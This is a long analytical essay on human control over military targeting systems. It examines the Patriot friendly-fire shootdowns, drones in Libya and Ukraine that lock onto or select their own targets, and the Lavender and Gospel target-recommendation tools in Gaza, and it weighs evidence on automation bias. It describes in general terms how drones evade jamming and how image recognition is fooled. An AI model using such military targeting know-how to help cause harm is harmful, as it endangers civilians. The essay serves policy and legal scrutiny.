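The Army had meanwhile cut its crews' training and staffed them with less experienced soldiers. Key posts in the chain of command also went to inexperienced soldiers. Hawley reports that the Army's own board of inquiry criticised the emphasis on "rote drills" and considered Patriot too lethal for crews with so little preparation. He concludes that a supervised system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. American air defences were supposed to operate under "positive human control", but nobody had clearly defined the phrase, and Hawley says that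 developers and users were often satisfied with a "warm body" at the controls.

Two shootdowns can't show how often supervisors fail in this way, and experiments on automation bias are better evidence for that. *Machine Failing* also questions whether experience would have helped much, since even an expert would have had little time or information to overrule the computer. That argument is more persuasive for the F/A-18 than for the Tornado. In the Tornado case, someone who knew how often a descending aircraft could look like a missile might have waited a few more seconds, and by the board's account that would probably have been enough.

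### How much control did the crews have?

The rules of engagement allowed the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado to fire in self-defence or hold fire, but the crew lacked the information to make that choice well. They had only an unreliable symbol on a screen and an unanswered query. *Machine Failing* reports that operational tests had already shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the Army had neither corrected the fault nor included it in operator training. Because the crew did not know the symbol was unreliable, even the minute they had to decide gave them little control.

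In the F/A-18 shootdown, by contrast, commanders had put the launchers on standby, so every shot required a human decision. The director took the kind of positive action that Article 36 asks for, but did not realise that it would fire a missile. By Horowitz and Scharre's test, the director did not make an informed, conscious decision to use a weapon.

It's also hard to say who was responsible. Central Command found that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had fired in "perceived self-defense" and without negligence, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Nobody was disciplined for either that shootdown or the F/A-18's, although Hawley says an Army board recommended a reprimand for the director in the F/A-18 case, who had not aborted the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this unfair because the board was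 judging with hindsight and the crews had done what the Army taught them.

*Machine Failing* looks further back, to how the Army and its main contractor, Raytheon, developed the software. They settled the requirements early and left most user testing until near the end, when it was too late to change the basic design. Soldiers then had to cope with the software's limitations. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition is probably not met here, because most of the people who knew about the faults were not the ones deciding whether to fire.

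### Can missile defence work at human speed?

Defenders of automatic mode can cite the Air Force's response to the second shootdown. The Air Force, which has operational control over Patriot units, barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. A ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can obtain that permission, so in Hawley's view the order removed Patriot from combat, though luckily there were no more Iraqi missiles to stop.

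Failing to intercept a missile can kill people too. In the last days of the 1991 Gulf War, a Scud that Patriot did not intercept hit an American barracks in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. A timing error in the software caused the failure, not hesitation by the crew. But if dozens of missiles arrive together, soldiers who check each track may be overwhelmed. Hawley himself accepts that defending against such an attack requires a high level of automation, and he warns against trusting the machine too little as well as too much.

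The argument is sound for a mass attack, but in Iraq in 2003 friendly flights far outnumbered enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition flights in thirty days and nine engagements of ballistic missiles, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. If the software had mistaken one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have reported about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones. Nearly a third of its missile warnings would then have been wrong, even though it identified 99.99 per cent of flights correctly. In a heavy attack with few friendly aircraft nearby, a crew could reasonably trust the same warnings much more.

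The case for machine speed depends on the threat and on what else is in the sky. It is stronger for ballistic missiles than for the Tornado shootdown, where the Patriot crew apparently had time to wait, although waiting would have risked their own lives if the track had been a real missile. An exception for weapons that target only missiles would also depend on accurate classification, since Patriot's computer classified the aircraft as a missile in both shootdowns.

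### What changed afterwards

The RAF board and the commander who reviewed its work recommended research into how the Tornado's IFF could fail, a cockpit warning for every kind of failure, and a check after take-off in which a controller queries each aircraft. They also wanted closer coordination between those who plan air routes and those who run air defences. The Ministry of Defence said in May 2004 that work on the recommendations was under way.

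The US Defense Science Board asked for more operator control, supported by new software, displays and training. It also wanted the encrypted IFF repaired. The IFF had performed badly in many exercises before the war, and the board was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it. The Army produced new software and tested a battalion-level coordination centre, where a larger team with more information would make engagement decisions instead of two people in a van. Instructors began using scenarios like the 2003 shootdowns and teaching trainees how to question a classification.

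The results were mixed. When a unit tested the new software and the coordination centre in about 2006, Hawley and his team found that the unit's training had gone badly and that friendly-fire errors like those in Iraq were still far too frequent. In 2017 the Air Force still held authority to approve Patriot shots. Training was not much longer than before, and the Army still moved soldiers on before they became really proficient. Similar errors kept appearing in tests of software upgrades, particularly when crews faced unscripted events they had not seen before.

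## Drones that choose targets in Libya and Ukraine

A Patriot crew sits near its launchers and can abort an interceptor in flight. The operator of a small attack drone may be 20 kilometres away, connected only by radio, and in Ukraine both armies work hard to break that connection. This is the main reason engineers have moved one task after another from the operator to a computer on the drone. People disagree about whether some of these drones already count as autonomous weapons.

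### Four tasks that software can take over

*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, notes that Ukraine has no formal definition of "autonomous" and that its military uses the word interchangeably with "unmanned". A Ukrainian "autonomous system" may therefore be a robot that someone steers by hand. The label is less useful than knowing which of four functions the software performs and when a person last makes a decision about the target.

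Some drones navigate with a downward-facing camera and software that compares the view with stored satellite images. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine's Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes a drone that can correct its position when it recognises a crossroads, even with no satellite signal. A person may still choose the target after the drone arrives, so autonomous navigation alone does not reduce human control over targeting.

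Target-recognition software labels objects in the drone's video as tanks, artillery or infantry. The operator then picks one as the target, so she makes her last decision after the software has labelled the objects, as with the target lists that software made in Gaza.

In terminal guidance, the operator locks the target by marking an object on her screen. The software then keeps that object in view and steers the drone into it. Locking the target is her last decision, usually made some seconds before impact.

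Target selection is the only function that makes the drone an autonomous weapon. The drone searches an area or route for types of object on its target list and attacks one that nobody has individually chosen. The last human decision is the launch, which may come an hour before the attack.

The technical step from terminal guidance to target selection is small. A drone that can recognise a tank and follow whatever its operator locks onto needs little more than a rule for locking onto targets without the operator. This makes it hard for outside observers to tell whether a drone or its operator chose the target of an attack.

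### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The most famous claim that an autonomous weapon has attacked people comes from two paragraphs in a report by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which investigated breaches of the arms embargo. In 2020 the Tripoli government, with Turkish support, was driving back Khalifa Haftar's forces. The Panel wrote that Haftar's convoys and retreating troops were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", a small Turkish loitering munition. It said the weapons were "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition", and called this a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

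In its report, the Panel held Turkey responsible for transferring the Kargu-2 to Libya, in a case it dated to 27 May 2020. The Panel also believed the weapon could attack without a link to its operator.

The Panel's paragraphs do not establish that a Kargu-2 selected and attacked anyone by itself. The sentence about the hunt uses "or", so it would still be true if remotely piloted drones had done all the hunting. The sentence about connectivity describes what the weapons could do, not what any of them did, and a drone that merely follows a target its operator has locked does not need a link either. The word "find" suggests that the munition searches for targets, but the Panel does not explain in these paragraphs what it searched for or how it told a soldier from anyone else.

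The Panel gives no date, place or victim for an autonomous attack. A 2021 press report, kept in the AI Incident Database, noted that the Panel had not said whether these attacks killed or injured anyone. The Panel did attribute heavy losses among Haftar's air-defence systems to the armed drones and autonomous weapons together, without separating the two. Its account of the fighting draws on confidential military sources, UN reporting, published analysis and social media commentary.

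The report is good evidence that the weapon was in Libya, reasonable evidence that someone flew it in combat, and weak evidence that its software chose the targets. The Panel's list of arms transfers also includes a Harpy, a radar-hunting munition that had operated for years without human approval of its targets, but that entry drew far less attention.

### How jamming breaks the link

Most attack drones in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones. Radio carries video from the drone to the pilot's goggles and steering commands back to the drone. Jammers disrupt this link by transmitting noise on the same frequencies. As the drone approaches its target, it usually gets further from the pilot and closer to the enemy's jammers, so the link tends to fail near the end of the flight, when the pilot most needs it. Jammers also disrupt satellite navigation.

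A drone can also lose its connection to the operator without enemy interference. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator and now an analyst in a Ukrainian drone regiment, gave the example of the Hornet, a medium-range drone that communicates through a Starlink terminal. In a steep dive, its antenna can lose the satellite signal. *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*, the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN's summary of a Business Insider report, quotes him as calling target lock "very useful" for this reason.

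In one attack near Borysivka, a Russian-held border village, people chose the target and software guided the drone's final dive. Reconnaissance had found signs that a Russian drone crew was moving into some abandoned warehouses. Two pilots attacked with ordinary drones and lost both to jamming. A third pilot, Lipa, then flew a Bumblebee, a quadcopter with onboard guidance. His navigator confirmed the building by comparing the camera picture with a digital map, though neither the two men nor the software could see who was inside. Lipa locked onto the building and handed over control, and the drone dived. Near the ground it lost all contact with the men, but it hit the outer wall and exploded. VTC News' *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu*, which recounts the attack, says nobody knows whether it hurt any soldiers.

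Russia has added similar guidance. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, Russian developers announced serial production of the Tyuvik, a light attack drone, in May 2025. They say it strikes by itself after an operator determines the target.

### What the hit rates are worth

The most widely quoted figures come from the CSIS study. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* reports that, according to the study, onboard guidance raises the hit rate of FPV drones from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, so one or two drones can do what would otherwise take eight or nine. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, sells a guidance module for $50 to $100.

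These numbers come from dozens of interviews with soldiers and manufacturers, not from a count of strikes. The baseline is also uncertain. In 2024 an unnamed Ukrainian official told Reuters that manually flown drones were hitting their targets 30 to 50 per cent of the time, a figure that GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia* repeats. If that baseline is right, guidance roughly doubles the hit rate, whereas the CSIS baseline implies a fivefold increase. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets* repeats a claim that AI makes inexperienced operators "up to four times more effective", which gives a maximum but not a typical gain.

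Users rate these systems' ability to follow moving targets less highly than makers do. The most common Ukrainian system, the VGI-9, can reportedly follow a vehicle moving at up to 80 kilometres an hour. But Bohdan, a drone pilot whose brigade had tested AI targeting, told Euromaidan Press that it was "still raw, unfinished tech" and worked poorly against a vehicle on uneven ground. His brigade may have tested a different or older system.

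Still, pilots find the guidance useful. One pilot, Mex, told Reuters for *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025) that he could not have hit a target 20 kilometres away without it. Reuters described the target as "what appeared to be a Russian tank". The Bumblebee's maker counted over 1,000 combat flights by the spring of 2025, and pilots report thousands more since.

Ukraine bought its first 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about half a per cent of the roughly two million drones it made that year. The newsletter Trench Art dates the large-scale use of AI targeting to 2025 on FPV drones and 2026 on fixed-wing, medium-range drones. The weapons expert Amy McAuliffe, writing in September 2026, thinks such systems are still a small share of the millions of drones both sides have launched, but adds in *Lethal algorithms* that reliable numbers do not exist.

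### A lost link, 500 metres from the target

Suppose an operator sees a military lorry parked on a farm track. She checks the surroundings, finds nobody nearby and locks the drone onto the lorry. The drone is flying at 100 kilometres an hour and is 500 metres away when a jammer cuts the link, so it will hit the lorry in 18 seconds.

If nothing changes in those 18 seconds, she has kept most of the control that matters, because she knew what the object was and where it stood, and she decided to attack it. She can no longer stop the attack, just as a gunner can't stop a shell already in the air. She is still "in the loop" by the usual definition, since she authorised this engagement.

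**The vehicle moves.** If the lorry rolls 30 metres along the empty track and the drone follows, little has changed. But if the lorry flees at 80 kilometres an hour, the fastest speed the VGI-9 is supposed to handle, the drone gains on it by only 20 kilometres an hour and needs 90 seconds to catch up, assuming its battery lasts. By then the lorry has travelled two kilometres and may be in a village. Although the lock works perfectly and the drone attacks the lorry she selected, she loses control over the likely harm to civilians when the lorry leaves the area she checked.

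The lock may also fail. If the lorry passes behind trees and a bus comes out on the other side, the software may start tracking the bus instead. She would then also lose control over the choice of target, although nobody intended this.

Ten seconds before impact, a farmer walks up to the parked lorry. With a working link, the operator could see him and steer the drone into the field. Without one, the drone continues, because its software follows the lorry regardless of who is nearby. She lost the ability to spare the farmer when the link failed, eight seconds before he appeared.

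Whether that makes the attack unlawful, or even careless, depends on what she could reasonably have foreseen. Eighteen seconds without a picture is a small risk on a remote track at night but a large one outside a busy market, and she has to consider this before she locks the target. She can also reduce the risk by waiting until the drone is closer. If the link fails at 100 metres, somebody has less than four seconds to walk into the area of the strike.

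Now suppose the drone is allowed to attack any other military vehicle if it loses the first. The lorry disappears into a barn, and the drone turns towards a pickup truck. The operator has never seen the pickup, does not know whether it is carrying soldiers or farmers, and cannot stop the attack. Human control over this second attack ended when she launched the drone with that permission, or when somebody else programmed the permission into it.

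The Decoder gives an average recognition range of one kilometre in combat, and a circle of that radius covers about three square kilometres. She keeps some control if the rule permits only vehicles in the same convoy, on a road that the army knows is closed to civilians, but very little if it permits anything in the circle that resembles a military vehicle.

A designer could prevent most of these problems by making the drone crash harmlessly whenever it loses the link, but then jamming would again be enough to stop an attack. A more practical compromise, though it would not save the farmer, is to let the drone finish an attack on the locked object but forbid it to lock another one. The drone would also have to abort if the object left a set area or the software was no longer sure that it was following the right thing.

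### Has a drone already selected its own target?

The best-documented case is a Russian attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. On 6 July 2026 a Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing drone, exploded near a petrol station and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the evidence from a New York Times investigation. Operators apparently programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station and left its software to pick the exact point of impact, probably a propane tank.

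The drones in these attacks had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and the half-dozen flying together on 6 July sent no radio signals. This practically rules out a remote pilot, but it is weak evidence that the drones chose their own targets, because a drone flying to fixed coordinates needs no antenna either. Small Nvidia computers in the wreckage provided stronger evidence. They were not encrypted, and Ukrainian experts say they held terrain images for navigation and code listing the types of object the drone should recognise and attack.

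Most of this account comes from one side in the war. Nvidia confirmed that the reporters' photographs showed its Jetson Orin modules, which are ordinary commercial products. But those modules came from two other drones, and the wreckage of the one that killed three people does not appear in the article. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS nevertheless considers the attack the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*.

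Others describe the same drone as less autonomous. McAuliffe speaks of "partial autonomy". According to Digi24's *În câțiva ani, vom trăi ca în filmul Terminatorul*, Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, called it a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to follow certain objects. The disagreement is partly about whether the "target" was the petrol station, which people selected, or the propane tank, which the drone selected. If it was the station, the drone chose only an aim point. Amoroso and Tamburrini would ask whether the people who launched the drone had set such narrow limits that they had effectively chosen the target themselves, and for a single petrol station they may well have.

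The drone failed to clear an apartment building on its approach, hit a wall and exploded above people who were sheltering there. The deaths resulted from this flying error, not from misidentifying a propane tank. A pilot with a working link might have pulled up or turned away, though pilots also crash drones into buildings. The people who chose the petrol station as a target were responsible for judging whether it was a lawful one.

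The V2U, another Russian drone, seems to fit the definition of an autonomous weapon better. According to Tom's Hardware, it has been in combat since February 2025, and McAuliffe says it can select and attack targets after launch. Ukrainian analysts found the same Nvidia module inside, and the variants from late 2025 had no equipment for outside communication. Neither source identifies a particular strike in which the V2U was shown to have chosen the target.

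Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently Ukraine's defence minister, said that a fully autonomous system had attacked fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea, and that quadcopters had killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024. McAuliffe questions reports of autonomous quadcopters near Bakhmut, because the drones were apparently preprogrammed and may not have selected targets. Operation Spider's Web, the Ukrainian attack on Russian air bases in June 2025, is also hard to classify. People had chosen the bases and the routes, but according to Ukraine, drones that lost their signal continued along those routes, and their warheads armed automatically on detecting a target.

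The Decoder reports, however, that CSIS found no system on the Ukrainian battlefield that finds, selects and attacks targets by itself, though the study's examples date from 2024. Zhluktenko said in August 2026 that all systems in the field still have a human in the loop "to a significant extent". He is well placed to know about Ukrainian drones, but less so about Russian ones.

In April 2026 Hepworth and colleagues, who want machines to act within a commander's stated intent, doubted that anyone could easily name a fully autonomous weapon that an army had successfully deployed. They made the remark in passing, without surveying the evidence. They also pointed out that there is no accepted standard for deciding whether a weapon is fully autonomous. The strike in Zaporizhzhia came three months later, but the drone missed, so it does not strictly refute a claim about successful weapons. The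 Harpy is harder to reconcile with their claim because it already meets the usual definition, so they would have to mean something more demanding by "fully autonomous".

Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots take the opposite view. In their joint statement, published by Human Rights Watch (2026) in November, just before a treaty conference in Geneva, Amnesty's Carolyn Horn says there are growing reports that armies are already testing, integrating and deploying autonomous weapons. The three groups name no weapon or incident in the statement.

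By the ordinary definition, the campaigners are probably right. Armies have had a few such weapons for years, and the evidence that Russia has added more is fairly strong, though one-sided. There is no good public evidence yet of a drone that searches a wide and varied area and reliably picks out military targets there. Many people imagine such a drone when they hear "fully autonomous", and Hepworth and colleagues' scepticism is most reasonable when applied to it.

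### The military case, and the case against it

The usual arguments for autonomy, that it defeats jamming, saves drones and helps poorly trained pilots, are persuasive but mostly support terminal guidance. A human selects the target in the attacks behind the high hit rates, so those rates are not evidence that armies need drones that select targets too. Some drones avoid jamming by trailing a fibre-optic cable that jammers cannot affect, and Bohdan expected them to become more common. The cable keeps the pilot in control until impact, though a drone can carry only a limited length of it.

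Militaries have different reasons for letting a drone choose the target itself. A drone on a long flight may have no link to its operator for most of the way, and its target may have moved since launch. Ukraine also has fewer soldiers than Russia and hopes that one person will be able to handle many drones at once, which is impossible if that person has to choose every target. Where the alternative is a drone that flies blindly to a set of coordinates, rather than one flown by an attentive pilot, a drone that can recognise a fuel tank on arrival may well hit fewer people nearby.

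The first objection to letting drones choose targets is that training their software on thousands of images of a "military lorry" or a "person" does not enable it to tell whether the lorry is now carrying refugees or the person is trying to surrender. An enemy can also deceive the software. In Zaporizhzhia, people have propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse drones' image recognition. If this works, the drone may miss or attack something else that looks more like a propane tank.

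The campaigners also warn that nobody will be held accountable for unlawful deaths. Hepworth and colleagues reply that people always make a chain of decisions before a weapon is deployed. That is true, and investigators should trace those decisions. But a general, a programmer and a launch crew can all be responsible for a drone without any of them knowing what it is about to hit.

Finally, the parts are cheap and easy to get. Tom's Hardware puts the price of the simplest Jetson Orin at $249 and says that American export controls do not cover such modules, unlike the large chips in data centres. UNIAN's *Ми створили монстра*, which summarises another New York Times investigation, reports that many Ukrainian systems that still let a human intervene are also cheap, and that a good programmer anywhere could copy and modify them. Even if an army keeps a person in charge of selecting targets,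 others who copy its drones may not.

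## AI target recommendations in Gaza

In Gaza a person approved the targets, at least formally, so people disagree about how much control that approval gave them, rather than about whether a drone chose its own target, as in Libya and Ukraine.

On 7 October 2023, Hamas-led militants killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel and abducted about 240. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) responded with a bombing campaign, and the Gaza Health Ministry counted about 15,000 Palestinian deaths in the first six weeks. Two decision-support systems helped the IDF find targets. The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) recommends buildings and other structures to attack, while Lavender reportedly marks people.

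Most of what outsiders know about the two systems comes from +972 Magazine, a left-leaning Israeli publication, and its sister publication, Local Call, which interviewed anonymous intelligence officers. *‘A mass assassination factory’*, published in November 2023, draws on interviews with seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence. *‘Lavender’* (2024) draws on interviews with six officers who had served in the war and worked with AI-generated targets. The IDF disputes much of what these sources said.

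### From data to a name on a list

According to the six officers, Lavender learned from data about known members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It then searched for their characteristics in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents, and rated almost everyone from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. A book that +972 Magazine attributes to the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, gives examples of characteristics such a program might look for, including sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones every few months.

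A person becomes a target only if their rating meets a threshold that someone has set. B., a senior officer, said that on days without enough targets his unit attacked at a lower threshold, which made the program mark more people. The list of marked people peaked at 37,000. A source who had worked with the data scientists said they used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and trained the program partly on data about civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. If so, the program learned to treat some civilian patterns of communication as suspicious.

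An officer then checked the name. Other software linked the man to his family's home, and a program called Where's Daddy? alerted officers when he entered it. Before the air force bombed the house, officers compared the expected civilian deaths with a fixed limit. Two sources put that limit at 15 or 20 for a junior militant in the first weeks of the war.

The sources describe the Gospel in less detail. It processes large amounts of intelligence and recommends places to bomb, including the homes of suspected militants. A human looks over each recommendation before the attack, but a former officer said this need not take long.

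Neither system is an autonomous weapon, and by the usual definition both keep a human in the loop.

### Three much-quoted numbers

The figure of 20 seconds per target comes from B., who was describing his own checks on the junior suspects that Lavender marked. He did dozens a day and said he "had zero added value as a human" apart from being a stamp of approval. He only made sure that the target was a man, for instance from the voice on the phone, since the armed wings have no women. Other sources agreed that this was the only check the army required on a junior suspect's identity. It would reveal that a militant's wife was now using his phone, but not that he had given it to his son or brother. B. said most of Lavender's mistakes were of the second kind.

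The 10 per cent error rate comes from a check that intelligence staff reportedly made about two weeks into the war. They examined several hundred of Lavender's names by hand and found that 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without looking at the underlying intelligence. A random sample of that size gives a decent estimate, but only for the threshold and the definition of an operative in use that week. If officers later lowered the threshold, the error rate presumably rose.

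The November report mentions an Israeli estimate of about 30,000 Hamas members in Gaza. If Lavender's list of 37,000 people was meant to contain only Hamas members, at least 19 per cent of them were wrongly listed. But the estimate is rough, and Lavender also marked members of Islamic Jihad, who could account for much of the difference.

The rise from 50 targets a year to 100 a day often appears alongside these anonymous claims, but Aviv Kochavi, a former IDF chief of staff, gave the figure on the record in a June 2023 interview with the news site Ynet, as The Jewish Press (2024) reports. He was describing an 11-day operation in 2021, and he credited a targeting directorate of hundreds of people who used AI. In +972 Magazine's translation, he said there had been "times" when the army created only 50 targets a year in Gaza. The 730-fold increase therefore compares a wartime peak with a quiet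 year. While still chief of staff, he had made a much more modest claim, quoted by the news digest Daily Alert, that the number of targets that once took a year now took "a month or two", a six- to twelve-fold increase.

The sources also disagree about timing. One source, E., said the mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two of the war. Others said the army did not approve the sweeping use of Lavender until about two weeks in. They may have meant different things, but it is hard to tell from their accounts how long officers worked the way B. describes.

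### The military's reply

The IDF's fullest answer is a statement in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). It describes Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army may attack. The IDF denies using any AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether someone is one. It says its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and the IDF's own additional restrictions.

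The IDF statement says that commanders weigh the expected military advantage against the expected civilian harm for each target, using all the information available at the time, and do not set limits by category. It says they also choose a bomb to suit the building and its surroundings, and that most of the bombs are precision-guided, while aircraft computers calculate the release point for the others. The IDF "outright rejects" the claim that it had any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. It says that Hamas deliberately places fighters and weapons among civilians, and the unnamed officers partly agree.

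The military also defended Lavender publicly through a spokesman, Nadav Shoshani, on 7 April 2024, according to UPI (2024). OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reports the military's claim that the Gospel helped to identify enemy fighters and equipment rapidly while reducing civilian casualties.

Much of this reply concerns what the rules require, while the officers describe what people did, so both accounts could be largely true. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), an article on the international law blog Opinio Juris, also finds them at least partly consistent. However, the two accounts contradict each other on whether the IDF had software that predicts who is a militant.

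Besides its anonymous sources, the magazine obtained footage of a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University by "Colonel Yoav", the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre. He described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, ranks them and applies a threshold. He said the army had used it in May 2021 and stressed that people make the final decision. His account is hard to reconcile with the denial, unless the army had since abandoned the system or does not regard such a ranking as a prediction. But the lecture does not confirm the 20-second checks or the error rate.

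Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four digital tools the IDF used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations, which put civilians at risk. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that nobody can fully verify the reported claims unless the IDF gives access to its systems.

### How long would a proper review take?

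The following calculation is illustrative and does not reconstruct how any Israeli unit worked. It assumes that 10 per cent of the recommendations are wrong and compares a 20-second check with a 30-minute one, first for 100 recommendations in a day and then for a list of 37,000.

| | 100 recommendations | 37,000 recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time at 20 seconds each | 33 minutes | 206 hours |
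| Staff time at 30 minutes each | 50 hours | 18,500 hours |
| Wrong recommendations at 10 per cent | 10 | 3,700 |

The longer check takes 90 times as long, but it is feasible. Seven analysts working eight-hour shifts could complete 50 hours of review in a day, and Kochavi's directorate had hundreds of people. Two hundred analysts could review the whole list of 37,000 in about twelve working days. The IDF said it attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war, or about 430 a day. Twenty-seven analysts could have spent half an hour on each of those.

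Half an hour may be too little, though. Before the war, officers went through what the sources call a lengthy process to confirm that one man was a senior militant and find out where he lived. RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI* also predicts that commanders will want several people to cross-check a recommendation, which would use up some of the time the software saves. Thirty minutes is no better than 20 seconds if the analyst sees only Lavender's rating. She also needs evidence she can check, such as records of who has used a phone over the past month, which may show that it now belongs to the militant's brother.

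### Experiments on automation bias

More time also helps only if people are willing to overrule the software. Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote the CNAS definition of meaningful human control, and Lauren Kahn tested this in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, some with advice from a human or an AI aid. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Automation bias appeared among people who knew a little, and levelled off among those who knew most. The difficulty of the task and whether the aid was described as highly competent also mattered.

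Horowitz and Kahn could not assign people their background knowledge at random, so something else about people with a little knowledge may explain the pattern. Their results therefore don't show that a short introduction to AI is worse for an officer than none.

In an experiment, the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues (1999) gave some participants in a simulated flight task a computer aid that was usually right. These participants missed events that the aid failed to flag, and they followed its wrong advice even when reliable instruments in front of them contradicted it. Participants without the aid did better at monitoring.

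Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) did not find the effect in three experiments in the Netherlands, which had 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, the last group all civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm's advice than a human expert's. In the second experiment they were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype, whichever source it came from, but this did not recur among the civil servants. The lack of a difference between algorithm and expert is only partly reassuring, because people can trust both too much.

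Experiments like these assign the aid at random, so they can show that it causes errors, but not how often an officer in a war would approve a wrong target. An officer has training and perhaps other intelligence, so she might do better than the participants. But she might also have lost a friend two days earlier, have a superior shouting at her for more targets, or risk her career by rejecting the advice. Participants in the Dutch experiments faced none of these pressures.

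Automation bias may also be the wrong term for much of what B. describes. He and his colleagues said they were essentially told to treat Lavender's output as an order and did not have to look at the evidence, and an officer who obeys that instruction may not be biased at all.

### Time pressure from above

Amoroso and Tamburrini, who earlier proposed different levels of control for different weapons, have since worked with the legal scholar Diego Mauri to extend the idea to decision support. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) distinguishes time pressure set by a missile's flight, as in nuclear early warning, from time pressure that commanders create themselves, as they did in Gaza if the reports are right.

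When software proposes targets faster than people can check them, commanders can add reviewers, accept fewer targets or make the reviewers hurry. According to the sources, commanders made the reviewers hurry. One source who had worked in the targeting directorate said, "We are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate", and B. recalled superiors demanding more targets.

Amoroso and colleagues then explain why a hurried reviewer tends to agree with the software's recommendation. They draw on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slower analysis, which people tend to skip under pressure. The reviewer starts from the recommendation on her screen, and finding a reason to doubt it takes effort. She may also copy senior colleagues who approve quickly. And she knows that her superiors will blame her personally for a wrong rejection,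 while she can blame the software for a wrong approval.

Amoroso and colleagues argue that decision-support software needs special rules even though a person always makes the final decision, because that person's approval is a façade if working conditions prevent them from catching the software's mistakes. They propose that people who use such software must be able to assess whether its inferences are true, form a considered judgement about its advice, foresee the likely effects of acting on it, and filter out what they do not trust. Their remedies include better design and training and, ideally, a treaty.

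Jason DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, similarly argues in *The End of the Loop* (2026) that the Pentagon should drop "human in the loop" as a test and apply meaningful human control instead, including to the software used to develop targets.

The arithmetic above supports the argument about time pressure. An army with hundreds of targeting staff and 100 recommendations a day can spend more than 20 seconds checking each one without giving up the attack, so if the checks were that short, someone with authority allowed it.

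The legal conclusions in *Warfare at AI Speed* are less secure, partly because the paper treats contested reports as largely established. If the reports are accurate, the army plausibly breached the duty of precaution, since a longer check seems to have been feasible. Amoroso and colleagues also argue that a known error rate of 10 per cent made attacks on unlawful targets virtually certain, and that accepting this breached the rules on distinction and proportionality. But any method, including careful work by human analysts, will produce some mistakes over thousands of attacks. Judging the 10 per cent rate would require knowing how often the old process was wrong and how many errors a feasible check would have removed.

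B. defended the software, saying he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days before. Another source thought it reasonable to reserve officers' time for checking senior commanders and accept the machine's margin of error for junior militants. B. has a point, because a consistent program may well make fewer mistakes than grieving people working alone. That supports letting the software search first, but the check should still follow. The other source's argument is weaker, since a man Lavender has wrongly marked as a junior militant needs the check just as much as one it has wrongly marked as a commander.

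### Can the same software improve precautions?

Defenders of decision support say it can help armies spare civilians. The duty of precaution requires only feasible steps, and software can make more steps feasible. It could warn that a suspect's phone has changed hands, estimate how many people are still in a building or point out a clinic next door. If it saves a team 50 hours of searching a day, the commander can use those hours to review 100 targets for half an hour each, or to find more targets. According to the later RUSI commentary, AI could refine military targeting, but the evidence from Gaza points to speed more than accuracy.

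The Gaza reports partly support the defenders. Five sources told +972 Magazine that the target files included an estimate of how many civilians an attack on a home was likely to kill, which a careful commander needs to know. By their account, though, senior officers then set a general limit. Under "Collateral Damage 5", for example, officers could attack any target whose file predicted five civilian deaths or fewer. B. said the limit for junior militants fell from 15 to five after the first week, which made attacks difficult, and then rose again. If that is accurate, the files gave officers the likely number of deaths, but people decided how many were acceptable. The IDF denies setting limits in this way. The sources also doubted the estimates, and B. said that in the first week officers often could not tell whether a family was at home.

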